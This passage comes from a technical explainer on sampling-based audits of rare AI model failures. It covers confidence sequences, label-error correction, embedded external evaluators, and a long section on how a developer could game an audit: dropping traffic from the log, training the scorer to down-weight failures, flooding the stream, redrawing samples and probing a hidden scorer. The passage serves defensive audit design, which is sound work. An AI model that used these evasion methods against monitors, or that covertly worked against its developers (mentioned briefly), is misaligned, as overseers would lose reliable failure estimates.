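2. Check it, and compute Z, which is the record's share of the total value, times the fraction that is wrong, divided by the chance it had of being drawn.
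3. If m is the true share, Z should on average equal R, which is m minus the misstated share already found. Multiply the gambler's money by 1 + b × (Z − R). The bet b is set before the draw and is small enough that the money can't fall below zero.
4. Rule out m if its gambler ever reaches 20 dollars. The values that survive form the interval.

The gambler betting against the true share plays a fair game, so their money averages one dollar at all times. If they stop playing on reaching 20 dollars, their chance of getting there is at most 1 in 20, because a higher chance would push the average above one dollar. This bound is called Ville's inequality. So there is at least a 95% chance that none of the checks rules out the true share.

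For example, suppose the claim is that 10% of a very large set of transcripts contain a failure. One possible bet multiplies the gambler's money by 1.1 after a harmless transcript and by 0.1 after a failure. This bet is fair if the claim is true, because 0.9 × 1.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. After 32 harmless transcripts in a row, the gambler has 21 dollars and the auditor can rule out a rate of 10%. With a sample size fixed in advance, 29 harmless transcripts would have been enough, so the auditor has to read three more to be able to stop at any time.

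### Choosing the next record

The guarantee holds however the auditor chooses the drawing chances, but good choices shorten the audit. Shekhar and colleagues propose three methods.

- **Sampling by value** draws each unchecked record with a chance proportional to its reported value. This keeps the largest possible Z small, which allows bigger bets.
- **Sampling by value times predicted error** also uses an AI system's prediction of how wrong each record is. With perfect predictions every Z would be the same, and there would be no noise at all. But if the system predicts almost no error for a record that is badly wrong, Z becomes enormous. Unless the auditor can rule this out, the gamblers have to bet very little.
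- **The control variate** keeps sampling by value and uses the predictions to remove luck from the results. If a draw happens to pick a record with an above-average predicted error, Z is probably too high by chance, so the method subtracts part of the excess. It learns from earlier checks how much to subtract. If the predictions turn out to be unrelated to the errors, the subtraction shrinks towards zero.

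The researchers tested these methods on 200 invented transactions, aiming for an interval 5 percentage points wide. In some versions, a few transactions were much larger than the rest. With uniform sampling and the betting intervals alone, the auditor had to check all 200. Sampling by value required clearly fewer checks. Also using predictions to set each transaction's chance of being drawn reduced the number further when every prediction was within 10% of the truth. The control variate saved many checks only when predictions and errors were closely related. Results were similar for samples of 250 house sales from King County, Washington, which had real prices but errors the researchers generated with a model.

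### A test on real labels

A later comparison by Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026), *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, is less favourable to these methods. They estimated the share of wrong labels in four real datasets to within 2 percentage points. The table gives the median number of checks in 100 runs, each limited to 5,000 checks.

| Method | Wildlife photos from Kenya | CIFAR-10N images | ImageNet images | News text |
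|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value times predicted error | over 5,000 | over 5,000 | 1,671 | 1,575 |
| Control variate | 2,016 | 2,404 | 2,631 | 233 |
| Lin and colleagues, uniform sampling | 814 | 980 | 1,539 | 293 |
| Lin and colleagues, guided sampling | 603 | 790 | 1,394 | 281 |

The poor result for predicted error matches the section on weights, where weights proportional to the failure probability did no better than uniform sampling. Very uneven sampling probabilities also force small bets. The guided method of Lin and colleagues instead samples from each group of similar records in proportion to the group's size times √(e × (1 − e)), where e is the predicted error rate. It mixes in 30% uniform sampling as a precaution.

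The control variate's 233 checks on news text also make it look better than it was, because a quarter of its runs never reached the target. On the wildlife photos, its intervals contained the true value throughout in only 90 of 100 runs, below the guaranteed minimum of 95.5%. The count was 97 or 98 on the other datasets, so the low figure on the photos may have been bad luck.

Bad predictions can make guided sampling slower than uniform sampling, but they don't invalidate its intervals. In the wildlife data, strongly overconfident predictions made it 43% slower. Ranking the groups in the wrong order for the first 100 checks made it 17% slower, even though the ranking was correct after that.

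### Stopping early with a reservoir

All these methods need the full list of records, because the auditor must be able to draw any unchecked record and must know the total value. An auditor with a reservoir has discarded most of the records, but can treat the 10,000 stored transcripts as the full list and use each transcript's correction factor as its value. The confidence sequence then covers the failure rate the auditor would get from reading all the stored transcripts, but not the rate in the stream.

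The difference is large for failure A, because even reading every stored transcript leaves a standard deviation of 590. Reading the whole reservoir can't settle a doubtful result the way counting every ballot can in an election, because the reservoir is only a sample.

Sampling by value also works badly here. The low-scored transcripts account for 99% of the total correction factor, so reviewers would read almost nothing else and would rarely see a case of failure A. The target precision in the test by Lin and colleagues, 2 percentage points, is too coarse to measure a failure rate of 0.02%.

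A simpler method is to plan a few stopping points. Reviewers read in key order, and the auditor computes an interval after 2,500, 5,000, 7,500 and 10,000 transcripts. If each interval has 98.75% confidence, the chance that any of the four is wrong is at most 5%, so the auditor can stop at any of them. Unlike a confidence sequence for the reservoir, each interval applies directly to the stream. The interval method must still work when there are few cases, as Wilson's does.

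### False positives among low-scored transcripts

So far every label has been correct. Let r be the share of real failures that reviewers recognise, and f the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless transcripts that they wrongly label as failures. If θ is the true failure rate, the measured rate is on average

r × θ + f × (1 − θ).

For a rare failure, f matters much more than r. Reviewers who miss 10% of cases make the estimate 10% too low, whatever the true rate. If they instead find every case of failure A, which has a true rate of 0.02%, but have a false-positive rate f of 0.1%, the measured rate is 0.12%, or about 12,000 cases instead of 2,000.

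This would be hard to notice from the labels alone. The weighted sample would contain about 60 real cases and 10 false positives, so 86% of the positive labels would be right. But about 7 of the false positives would have low scores, and each of those counts as about 1,480 cases.

The remedy that takes the least work is to have two more people read every transcript with a positive label. In this example, that means 140 extra readings, compared with 20,000 if three people read every transcript. This doesn't find failures that the first reader missed, so reviewers should also reread a random sample of the transcripts they labeled harmless.

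The auditor should correct the estimate for wrong labels every month, not only when it looks alarming. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues treat sudden rises as suspect because label errors push estimates for rare categories upwards. When an alert fires, the team relabels the sample and sends the positives that most affect the estimate to experts. This is sensible for alerts, but if an auditor corrected only the high estimates, the average over many months would be too low.

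### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If the auditor knows r and f, solving the formula for θ gives

θ = (measured rate − f)/(r − f).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends the correction for language models that grade answers, with a confidence interval that accounts for the uncertainty in r and f. In the example, (0.12% − 0.1%)/(100% − 0.1%) gives back 0.02%.

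The correction works badly for rare failures because it subtracts two nearly equal numbers. If an auditor estimated a false-positive rate of 0.1% by checking the labels of 25,000 harmless transcripts, Lee and colleagues' formula gives a standard error of 0.02 percentage points from that step alone, as large as the failure rate itself. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the correction also becomes unstable when r − f is small. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one error rate for a film catalogue was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

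Pinterest normally publishes the uncorrected figure. It applies the correction when the false-positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the gap between model and human labels nears the smallest change the metric has to detect. For failure A, the false-positive rate would be more than four-fifths of the measured rate.

The auditor also has to measure r and f on a sample drawn by the same design, and reweight the results. Suppose reviewers mislabel as failures 2% of harmless high-scored transcripts, which often resemble failures, but only 0.01% of harmless low-scored ones. Then f is about 0.03% across the whole stream. Counting the mistakes in the sample without reweighting gives 0.66%, because a third of the sample is high-scored. Using that figure in the correction would make the estimated failure rate negative. With reweighting, the same labels give 0.03% on average.

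Lee and colleagues show that the correction remains valid when the two sets of transcripts have different distributions. This holds if r and f are the same in both sets, as they might be if only the share of failures differs. It doesn't hold in the example, because f depends on the score. A collection of test cases chosen for convenience has the same weakness.

Reviewers' error rates can also depend on what they see. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the labeling form showed people the model's verdict, which could have biased their answers towards it. Hiding risk scores and model labels from reviewers avoids this.

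When a language model does most of the labeling, the auditor can avoid estimating r and f. Ao and colleagues start from the average model label and add a reweighted average of the differences between human and model labels in the cases people checked. The model's mistakes then cancel on average, but the people's own mistakes remain. The same is true of the two-stage design at the start of this section, because reviewers replace every flag with their own verdict and search a random part of the rest for missed cases.

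### Language models and people as labelers at Pinterest

Dobi and colleagues say that labeling with language models cut Pinterest's operating costs more than tenfold. They compared several kinds of labels with policy experts' verdicts in two policy areas. The table shows the differences, in percentage points, from a single review by a trained non-expert.

| Labels from | Violations found, area A | False-positive rate, area A | Violations found, area B | False-positive rate, area B |
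|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three people | +3.3 | −1.9 | +2.8 | −1.3 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | −8.0 | −2.7 | −7.5 | −0.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +4.0 | +3.3 | +8.2 | +3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −14.0 | −2.7 | −4.1 | +2.1 |
| Majority of three model calls | −5.0 | −2.7 | −0.4 | +0.6 |

A majority vote of three people was better than one person on both measures in both areas. The models differed widely. Gemini found more violations than a single person but raised more false alarms, while GPT-5.4 found fewer violations and raised fewer false alarms. In area A, a majority vote of model calls raised as few false alarms as the most cautious models and found more violations, while in area B it was about as good as a single person. These models are several generations old, so the gaps between them matter less than the benefit of voting.

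The table also shows how unreliable a single human review can be. The model's false-positive rate is 2.7 points below the person's, so the person's rate must be at least 2.7%, which is 27 times the rate in the example for failure A. Dobi and colleagues say that most false positives are borderline material, so the test cases were probably harder than ordinary traffic, and the figure may not apply to a whole stream.

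Voting can't remove errors that reviewers share. If three people each independently misjudged 2.7% of harmless cases, a majority vote would be wrong in only 0.2% of them, an improvement of 2.5 percentage points. The observed improvement in area A was 1.9 points, and a higher starting rate would normally make the expected improvement larger. Some content seems to mislead most people who read it. An auditor who finds such a transcript should rewrite the definition of the failure instead of adding more votes.

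### Transcripts that stay unlabeled

Some sampled transcripts never get a label, for example because they are too long to finish reading or are in a language nobody on the team reads. If a reviewer reads a transcript and still can't decide on a label, the auditor should record that as a separate verdict, because treating the transcript as unread would hide how many hard cases there are.

Suppose by the deadline the six reviewers have read all the high-scored transcripts but only half of the low-scored ones. An auditor who scaled up the result by the overall share of unread transcripts would be wrong about both failures.

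| Average estimate | Failure A | Failure B |
|---|---|---|
| Missing labels ignored | 1,900 | 500 |
| Scaled up by 10,000/6,660 | 2,850 | 750 |
| Post-stratified by score | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| True number | 2,000 | 1,000 |

Post-stratification estimates a separate failure rate for each score range. This removes the bias here because whether a transcript was read depended only on its score. The estimate is still less precise because half of the low-scored transcripts were not read.

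Liu cites advice to use no more than six or seven score ranges and notes that broad ranges make months easier to compare because fewer items change range when the developer retrains the classifier.

Post-stratification by score fails if reviewers put off long agent runs and failure A makes runs longer. The auditor can stratify by length as well, but this doesn't help if nobody has read any of the longest runs. A better solution is to draw a random sample of the unread transcripts and make sure that reviewers finish it. If 300 runs are unread and reviewers finish a random 30 of them, each of the 30 gets ten times the weight implied by its inclusion probability alone.

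## How a developer could game the sample, and how to prevent or detect it

In most audits the developer keeps the logs, runs the scorer and draws the sample. The developer also benefits from a good result, because a high failure rate can reduce its sales or delay a release.

The reweighted estimate is unbiased as long as the frame is complete, the random numbers are properly generated and the weights are recorded correctly, even if the risk score is poor. A developer who tampers only with the score therefore can't bias the estimate, but can make a failure very unlikely to appear in the sample. Errors in the frame, random numbers, weights or score can also happen by accident.

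| Point of control | Effect on the reweighted estimate | How it can happen without intent |
|---|---|---|
| What enters the frame | bias | nobody connects a new product to the log |
| The scorer | less precision | the developer repairs only the failures that the scorer finds |
| The weight formula | less precision, or bias if the records are wrong | somebody changes a setting in mid-month |
| Harmless high-scored traffic | less precision | staff run automated safety tests on the live system |
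| The random numbers | bias | an engineer repeats a draw that looked odd |
| Deletion or redaction after the draw | bias | a privacy review removes sensitive transcripts |

### Leaving transcripts out of the frame

Suppose a coding agent produces 5% of the transcripts in the running example and 40% of the cases of failure A. If the developer leaves the agent out of the sampling frame, the estimated number of cases averages 1,200 instead of 2,000, and an auditor can't detect the omission from the sample alone. The internal agent traffic that OpenAI's monitor missed is a real example of a coverage gap.

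An auditor can find a 5% gap by comparing the log with a count from another system, such as the number of requests on customers' bills. Election officials also need an independent count. Hall and colleagues mention a voting system in Humboldt County, California, whose database silently dropped 197 ballots. An election audit starts from a list of how many ballots each batch contains, and this list can't come from the counting machines, because the audit is meant to catch their errors. In the model from *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (Fuller, Harrison and Russell, 2026), counting every batch by hand takes 95% to 99% of the total audit time in large states when the winner's lead is moderate.

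Fuller and colleagues propose combining a trusted rough count of ballots with an untrusted exact count by machine. Weighing the ballots might give each batch's size to within 10%. Officials check the machines' figures against these weights, then draw batches at random, favouring those with larger reported sizes, and count them by hand. If every drawn batch matches, batches with substantially wrong counts probably hold only a small share of the ballots. An auditor could do the same with traffic, treating each hour as a batch and comparing the log for a few random hours with network records.

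The auditor can't detect a small, targeted omission from counts, though. If the developer removes only the 1,800 cases of failure A that score high, the log shrinks by 0.018% and the estimate averages 200. Planted test transcripts work better. The auditor opens accounts that look like those of ordinary customers, provokes the failure, and later checks that each conversation is in the log. If the developer removes a tenth of all failures, 29 planted cases give the auditor a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If it removes half, five are enough.

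The auditor has to look for the planted cases in the full log, because each has only a small chance of entering the sample. The auditor should also subtract them from the estimate. The method works only for failures that the auditor can provoke. But a developer can't selectively remove failures that it can't recognise, including those nobody has noticed.

### Tampering with the scorer or the weights

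Suppose the frame is complete, but the developer has trained the scorer to give every case of failure A a weight of 0.001. One of these cases then enters the reservoir about once in 60 years, and when it does, it counts as about 1.5 million transcripts. The estimate still averages 2,000, but it is zero in nearly every month.

Rescoring the stored transcripts won't expose this, because the transcripts with wrong scores are rarely among them. A minimum weight limits the damage. With the defensive mixture described earlier and λ = 0.2, the sample has a 33% chance of including at least one case of failure A, compared with 63% for a uniform reserve of 5,000 places.

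Having the auditor run the scorer is safer. The auditor can install it on the developer's servers so that unsampled conversations stay there, but should keep the scorer's instructions secret and change them from time to time. A developer who can query the scorer freely can learn which wording lowers the score. The drawback is cost, because using a language model to score ten million chats a month, at 2,000 tokens each, means processing 20 billion tokens.

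If the auditor can't do this, the developer can commit to a scorer before the month begins by handing over its cryptographic fingerprint. This is a short code that anyone can compute from a file, but nobody can feasibly make a second file with the same code. The auditor later runs the committed scorer on the uniform reserve and compares the results with the recorded scores. If the developer had lowered one score in a thousand, a reserve of 5,000 transcripts would include about five with lowered scores. If it had lowered only the scores of failure A, the reserve would include one on average, so the check could easily miss a narrow change. The check also can't reveal a blind spot the scorer had from the start.

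A scorer can lose its value without any tampering. *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* (Woodruff and Zhou, 2026) describes how even well-meant feedback can undermine streaming algorithms when an algorithm's output influences its later input. A developer who repairs every failure the scorer finds creates this kind of feedback loop. The repairs help users, but the scorer will miss a growing share of the remaining failures. The auditor can track this by recording how many of the failures in the uniform reserve have high scores.

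Tampering with the weights after scoring is more dangerous because it can bias the estimates. Suppose the sampler gives high-scored transcripts a weight of 25, but the developer records a weight of 50. The auditor then assumes that these transcripts were about twice as likely to enter the sample as they were, and the estimate for failure A averages about 1,100. The auditor could detect this from the stored counts, because the sample would imply only half as many high-scored transcripts as the log contains. To prevent it, the auditor and the developer should agree on the weight formula in writing before the month starts, and the auditor should recompute each weight from the recorded score.

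### Flooding the sample with harmless traffic

A developer can also make a failure harder to find without changing the sampler, by adding harmless transcripts that score high. Suppose it adds one million of them, for example by running an automatic test that asks about the chemistry of fireworks. The total weight of the stream rises from 14.9 million to 64.9 million, and a low-scored transcript's inclusion probability falls from 0.067% to 0.015%. The chance of finding failure B drops from 49% to 14%.

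| Design | Chance of at least one case of B | Cases of A in the sample | Standard deviation for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted reservoir, no added traffic | 49% | 60 | 590 |
| Weighted reservoir, flooded | 14% | 14 | 1,240 |
| Half the places in a uniform reserve, flooded | 41% | 8 | 890 |
| Separate reservoirs for high and low scores, flooded | 49% | 5 | 940 |

A uniform reserve of 5,000 places alone still has a 37% chance of holding a case of failure B, because the flood makes the stream only 10% longer. The weighted half raises that chance to 41%. Separate reservoirs, with 3,320 places for high-scored transcripts and 6,680 for the rest, keep the flood from reducing the chance of sampling failure B, since added high-scored traffic can't take places from low-scored transcripts. However, the number of failure A cases in the sample drops to about five.

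The estimated number of failures stays unbiased in all these designs, but the failure rate falls from 0.02% to 0.018% because the stream contains more harmless transcripts. An auditor should therefore report the number of failures as well as the rate, and leave out the developer's own test accounts if the log identifies them.

A flood this large is easy to notice because the number of high-scored transcripts rises elevenfold and the share of them that contain failure A falls from 1.8% to 0.16%. It is harder to tell whether the developer caused it, because a new group of users who discuss alarming subjects could have the same effect. The auditor can check how many accounts the extra traffic came from, and limit how much weight any one account can contribute in a day.

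### Redrawing the sample until it looks good

Even with a good scorer and a complete frame, the reservoir has a 51% chance of containing no cases of failure B. A developer who can draw several samples and choose which one to hand over can be almost certain of having one with no such cases.

| Draws to choose from | Chance of a weighted sample without B | Chance of a uniform sample without B |
|---|---|---|
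| 1 | 51% | 37% |
| 2 | 76% | 60% |
| 5 | 97% | 90% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 99% |

The developer can do this without storing the stream, by running ten reservoirs side by side in a single pass. It needs to know what to look for, but a language model could read all ten samples and pick the one with the fewest problems. Choosing the lowest of ten estimates for failure A would reduce the average estimate from 2,000 to just under 1,500.

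Uniform sampling does little to help, because the developer can still choose between samples. Inspecting the chosen sample does little either, because each of the ten is an ordinary draw. Its recorded inclusion probabilities were correct when it was drawn, but they don't account for the developer choosing it over the others.

A developer who controls the transcripts' identifiers can get the same result with one draw. If the sampler computes each random number from the identifier with a public hash function, the developer can work out in advance which identifiers would put a transcript in the reservoir. The developer can then keep changing the identifier of a transcript that contains a failure until the transcript would be left out.

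### Removing or redacting transcripts after the draw

Withholding failures from a finished sample biases the estimate just as deletion by users does. An auditor who knows which transcripts the draw selected can tell that some are missing but not what they contained. The possible error depends on the missing transcripts' inclusion probabilities. Ten missing high-scored transcripts could represent about 300 failures in the stream, while ten low-scored ones could represent about 14,800, seven times the true number of cases of failure A.

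An honest developer may also withhold a few transcripts because its lawyers or privacy team have good reasons to do so. Blacking out names and passages is better than removing whole transcripts, since a reviewer can often still label what is left. If the whole text is too sensitive to share, someone both sides trust can read it on the developer's premises and report only the label. The auditor should publish how many transcripts nobody outside the developer could read, with separate counts for high and low scores.

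### Biased samples that pass statistical tests

A developer can easily doctor a sample so that it still looks like honest traffic. *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara, 2019) shows how a company that makes unfair decisions could do this when publishing a subset of its records as proof of fairness. The company first fixes how many records the subset should contain from each combination of group and decision, so that the groups appear to get equal treatment. An algorithm then finds the subset that fills these quotas while staying as close as possible to the full data. It measures closeness by the Wasserstein distance, which is the least total change needed to turn one set of records into the other.

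In one experiment, an invented lender approves loans 20 percentage points more often for one of two groups. From 1,000 records, the algorithm picked 200 in which the gap was below 10 points. A detector compared the applicants' incomes with those of 200 other applicants, using a standard test that wrongly flags an honest lender 5% of the time. With suitable quotas, the test also flagged the doctored subset in about 5% of runs, so it was no help in detecting the doctoring. The method also worked on real data about criminal defendants in Florida, where doctored subsets of 2,000 records were no further from a reference set than random ones.

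The detector in these experiments had access only to people's characteristics in the reference set, not to the decisions. An auditor with an independent random sample that includes the model's replies has a better chance of detecting tampering. But hiding a rare failure requires far smaller changes than hiding unfair lending. To remove failure A, a developer has to swap about 60 of the 10,000 transcripts in the weighted sample, or two in a uniform sample, for similar harmless ones. The auditor should therefore check how the developer drew the sample, because very little can be learned from how it looks.

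### Adversaries who watch the reservoir

A developer could also cheat by choosing the items in the stream, without tampering with the sampler. *The Adversarial Robustness of Sampling* (Ben-Eliezer and Yogev, 2019) studies an adversary who sees the whole sample after every step and then picks the next item. The paper's main attack uses numbers between 0 and 1.

1. Send the midpoint of the current range.
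2. If the sampler stores it, continue with the upper half of the range. Otherwise, continue with the lower half.
3. Repeat until the stream ends.

The attacker chooses each new number to be larger than everything the sampler has stored and smaller than everything it has rejected. A sampler that keeps each item with a fixed probability therefore ends up with exactly the smallest numbers in the stream. The attack works almost as well on a uniform reservoir. But each new number halves the remaining range, and halving it ten million times takes numbers with about ten million binary digits, so Ben-Eliezer and Yogev call the attack theoretical.

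They also prove that no adversary can do much to distort the sampled share of a single property fixed in advance. For a uniform reservoir of 10,000 places, their bound implies that, with 95% probability, the share of transcripts with the property differs between sample and stream by less than 2.7 percentage points. For a million properties at once, the figure is 5.9 points. These bounds are reassuring for common properties, such as being in Vietnamese, but not useful for failure A, whose rate is 0.02%, because a sample without a single case would be well within them.

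*On the Adversarial Robustness of Online Importance Sampling* (Kenneth-Mordoch and Sapir, 2025) covers weighted sampling when an adversary chooses both the items and their inclusion probabilities. The estimated total still stays close to the true total throughout the stream, provided that the sampler uses fresh random numbers for every item and each item's probability is at least a minimum proportional to its share of the total so far. An earlier paper, *Adversarial Robustness of Streaming Algorithms through Importance Sampling* (2021), had a much weaker guarantee, under which the sample might have to grow by a factor as large as the length of the stream.

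This supports the main point about manipulated scores, but an auditor can't rely on it for rare failures. The method never removes a stored item, so the sample has no fixed size. Ignoring constants and logarithms, an auditor who wants to estimate a count of 2,000 failures to within 20% must include each one with a probability of at least 25/2,000, or 1.25%. Nobody knows in advance which transcripts contain the failure, so all ten million would need that probability, and the sample would hold about 125,000 transcripts.

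A developer can also exploit a fixed-size reservoir because later traffic can push a transcript out. If the developer sees that a case of failure B has entered, it can add about 300,000 harmless, high-scored transcripts, which doubles the total weight of the stream and gives the case an even chance of being pushed out. The estimate remains unbiased if the developer sees only which transcripts are stored, because a case that is still in the reservoir after the added traffic counts twice as much.

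If the developer also sees the keys, it can bias the estimate by adding traffic only when an incriminating transcript's key is close to the threshold. If the key is at 90% of the threshold, about 33,000 added transcripts are enough to displace it. When the key is much smaller, the developer adds nothing, so the incriminating transcripts that survive never get the extra weight that would offset the displaced ones. Closing the reservoir every day and starting a new one prevents this, because tomorrow's traffic can't displace anything in today's sample.

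### Fixing the records before the draw

Hall and colleagues list three requirements for checking an election by hand. Officials must report the subtotals before anyone selects batches to count, the ballots must be the ones voters could verify, and the count must be independent of the machines. An auditor can apply the same principles to transcripts with a daily procedure.

1. During the day, the developer gives each transcript an identifier and a score, and logs them with a cryptographic fingerprint of the text.
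2. At midnight, the developer closes the list and sends the auditor a fingerprint of the whole list.
3. Only then do the two sides produce a random number that neither could have predicted.
4. The sampler combines this number with each identifier to compute the keys, and keeps the transcripts with the smallest ones.
5. The developer shows the auditor the list and the sampled transcripts. The auditor recomputes the keys, checks that the right transcripts are there, and compares their texts with the fingerprints.

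After step 2, the developer can't change a score, an identifier or a transcript without changing a fingerprint. It can't choose between draws either, because one random number gives one sample. Some checks are also easier with an electronic list than with paper. Fuller and colleagues worry about ballots that share an identifier, because the counting software can then contain records that match no ballot and that nobody will draw. Officials have to estimate how common duplicates are from a sample of the paper ballots, whereas an auditor can find every duplicate in an electronic list by sorting it.

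The procedure needs a one-day buffer, like the one for scoring finished conversations, and the list adds about 20 megabytes a day. The list need not expose users, because a fingerprint doesn't reveal the text. But someone could guess a short message and check whether its fingerprint is on the list, so the developer should add a secret random string to each text before computing its fingerprint.

Election officials have often used dice to generate the random number. *Checking election outcome accuracy* (Dopp, 2009) describes a debate among campaigners for honest elections, some of whom prefer ten-sided dice because everybody understands them, while others prefer computer-generated numbers because they are more efficient and may be easier to verify. An auditor can roll 20 dice in front of witnesses and feed the result to a public computer program.

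Combining two secret numbers, one from each side, is simpler for a daily draw. Both sides first exchange fingerprints of their numbers, then reveal the numbers. Neither side can steer the result, but the one that reveals last sees it first and could refuse to continue. If a refusal led to a new draw for the whole month, one refusal would raise the chance of a sample without failure B from 51% to 76%. The agreement should say that if one side refuses, the other side's number alone decides the draw.

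None of this protects against transcripts missing from the list, so the auditor still needs reconciled counts and planted transcripts. Business customers could help by checking that their own requests are on the list.

Dopp also recommends letting candidates add suspicious-looking precincts to the randomly chosen ones. Calculations of how many precincts to audit often assume that a cheat would change only a limited share of the votes in each, because a larger change would look suspicious. Dopp argues that this assumption holds only if candidates can get suspicious precincts audited. Users and journalists could similarly submit transcripts to an AI auditor as proof that a failure happened, though these transcripts can't enter the estimate.

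### What access auditors had in late 2026

An outside auditor can apply these safeguards only if the developer agrees to them. Access improved considerably in the autumn of 2026. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had begun receiving access similar to an employee's. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams.

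This kind of access is especially useful for checking the frame. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the example that a company's monitors may not cover all deployments, a risk that tests of the final model can't settle. Someone with access to the logging code and billing system can investigate it.

Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified. Anthropic keeps some information confidential because it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. That is a fair concern, since a public list of every failure a scorer misses would also help people who want to misuse the model.

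Redactions can make a report hard to verify, as a dispute in December showed. METR had reported on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and a committee of the UK House of Commons asked for the full text. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused in a letter of December 4 because the redacted material could accelerate other developers, but acknowledged that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day and asked to see the report in confidence by December 11. The report isn't about transcripts, but confidential disclosure to a second reader would also suit an audit sample.

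OpenAI chose a narrower arrangement. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 16, names four assessors.

| Assessor | Task at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it |
| METR | misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and later a test of its monitors |
| Transluce | how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception and similar behaviour |
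| Goodfire | analysis of models' internal workings during training |

The assessors' time is limited. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

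Under the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but it may not request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. It can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The most important figures in a sampling audit are the numbers of transcripts read, failures found and transcripts withheld in each range of scores. These reveal little confidential information, so an agreement could exempt them from redaction in advance.

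One claim Apollo will assess is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. If Apollo read 10,000 random internal agent runs and found no attempt, it could rule out only rates above 0.03%, by the rule of three. Even that would hold only if Apollo would recognise every attempt and OpenAI hadn't chosen the runs. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on December 4 that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which might prevent Apollo from reaching a definite answer.

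### The dispute over 20 million ChatGPT logs

A court has ruled on whether an AI developer must give outsiders a random sample of conversations or only the relevant ones. The New York Times and other news organisations, which are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, asked for 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations drawn at random. OpenAI offered instead to search the sample itself and hand over the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work. It argued that more than 99.99% of the conversations were irrelevant to the case and that handing them all over would invade users' privacy. In November 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample, and in January 2026 District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order.

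OpenAI's proposal would have exposed far fewer users, but the plaintiffs would have received something like an archive of alerts. Its contents would have depended on OpenAI's search terms, and the plaintiffs couldn't have used it to estimate how common the copying was.

The privacy objection still matters. People tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and marriages, and a conversation can identify somebody even without names. The sample size should therefore depend on the question. In 20 million random conversations, a failure as common as failure A would appear about 4,000 times, which is enough to estimate its rate to within about 3%. An auditor who needs the rate only to within 20% would need only about 500,000 conversations. Reviewers could read the conversations on the developer's premises and take away only the labels and inclusion probabilities.
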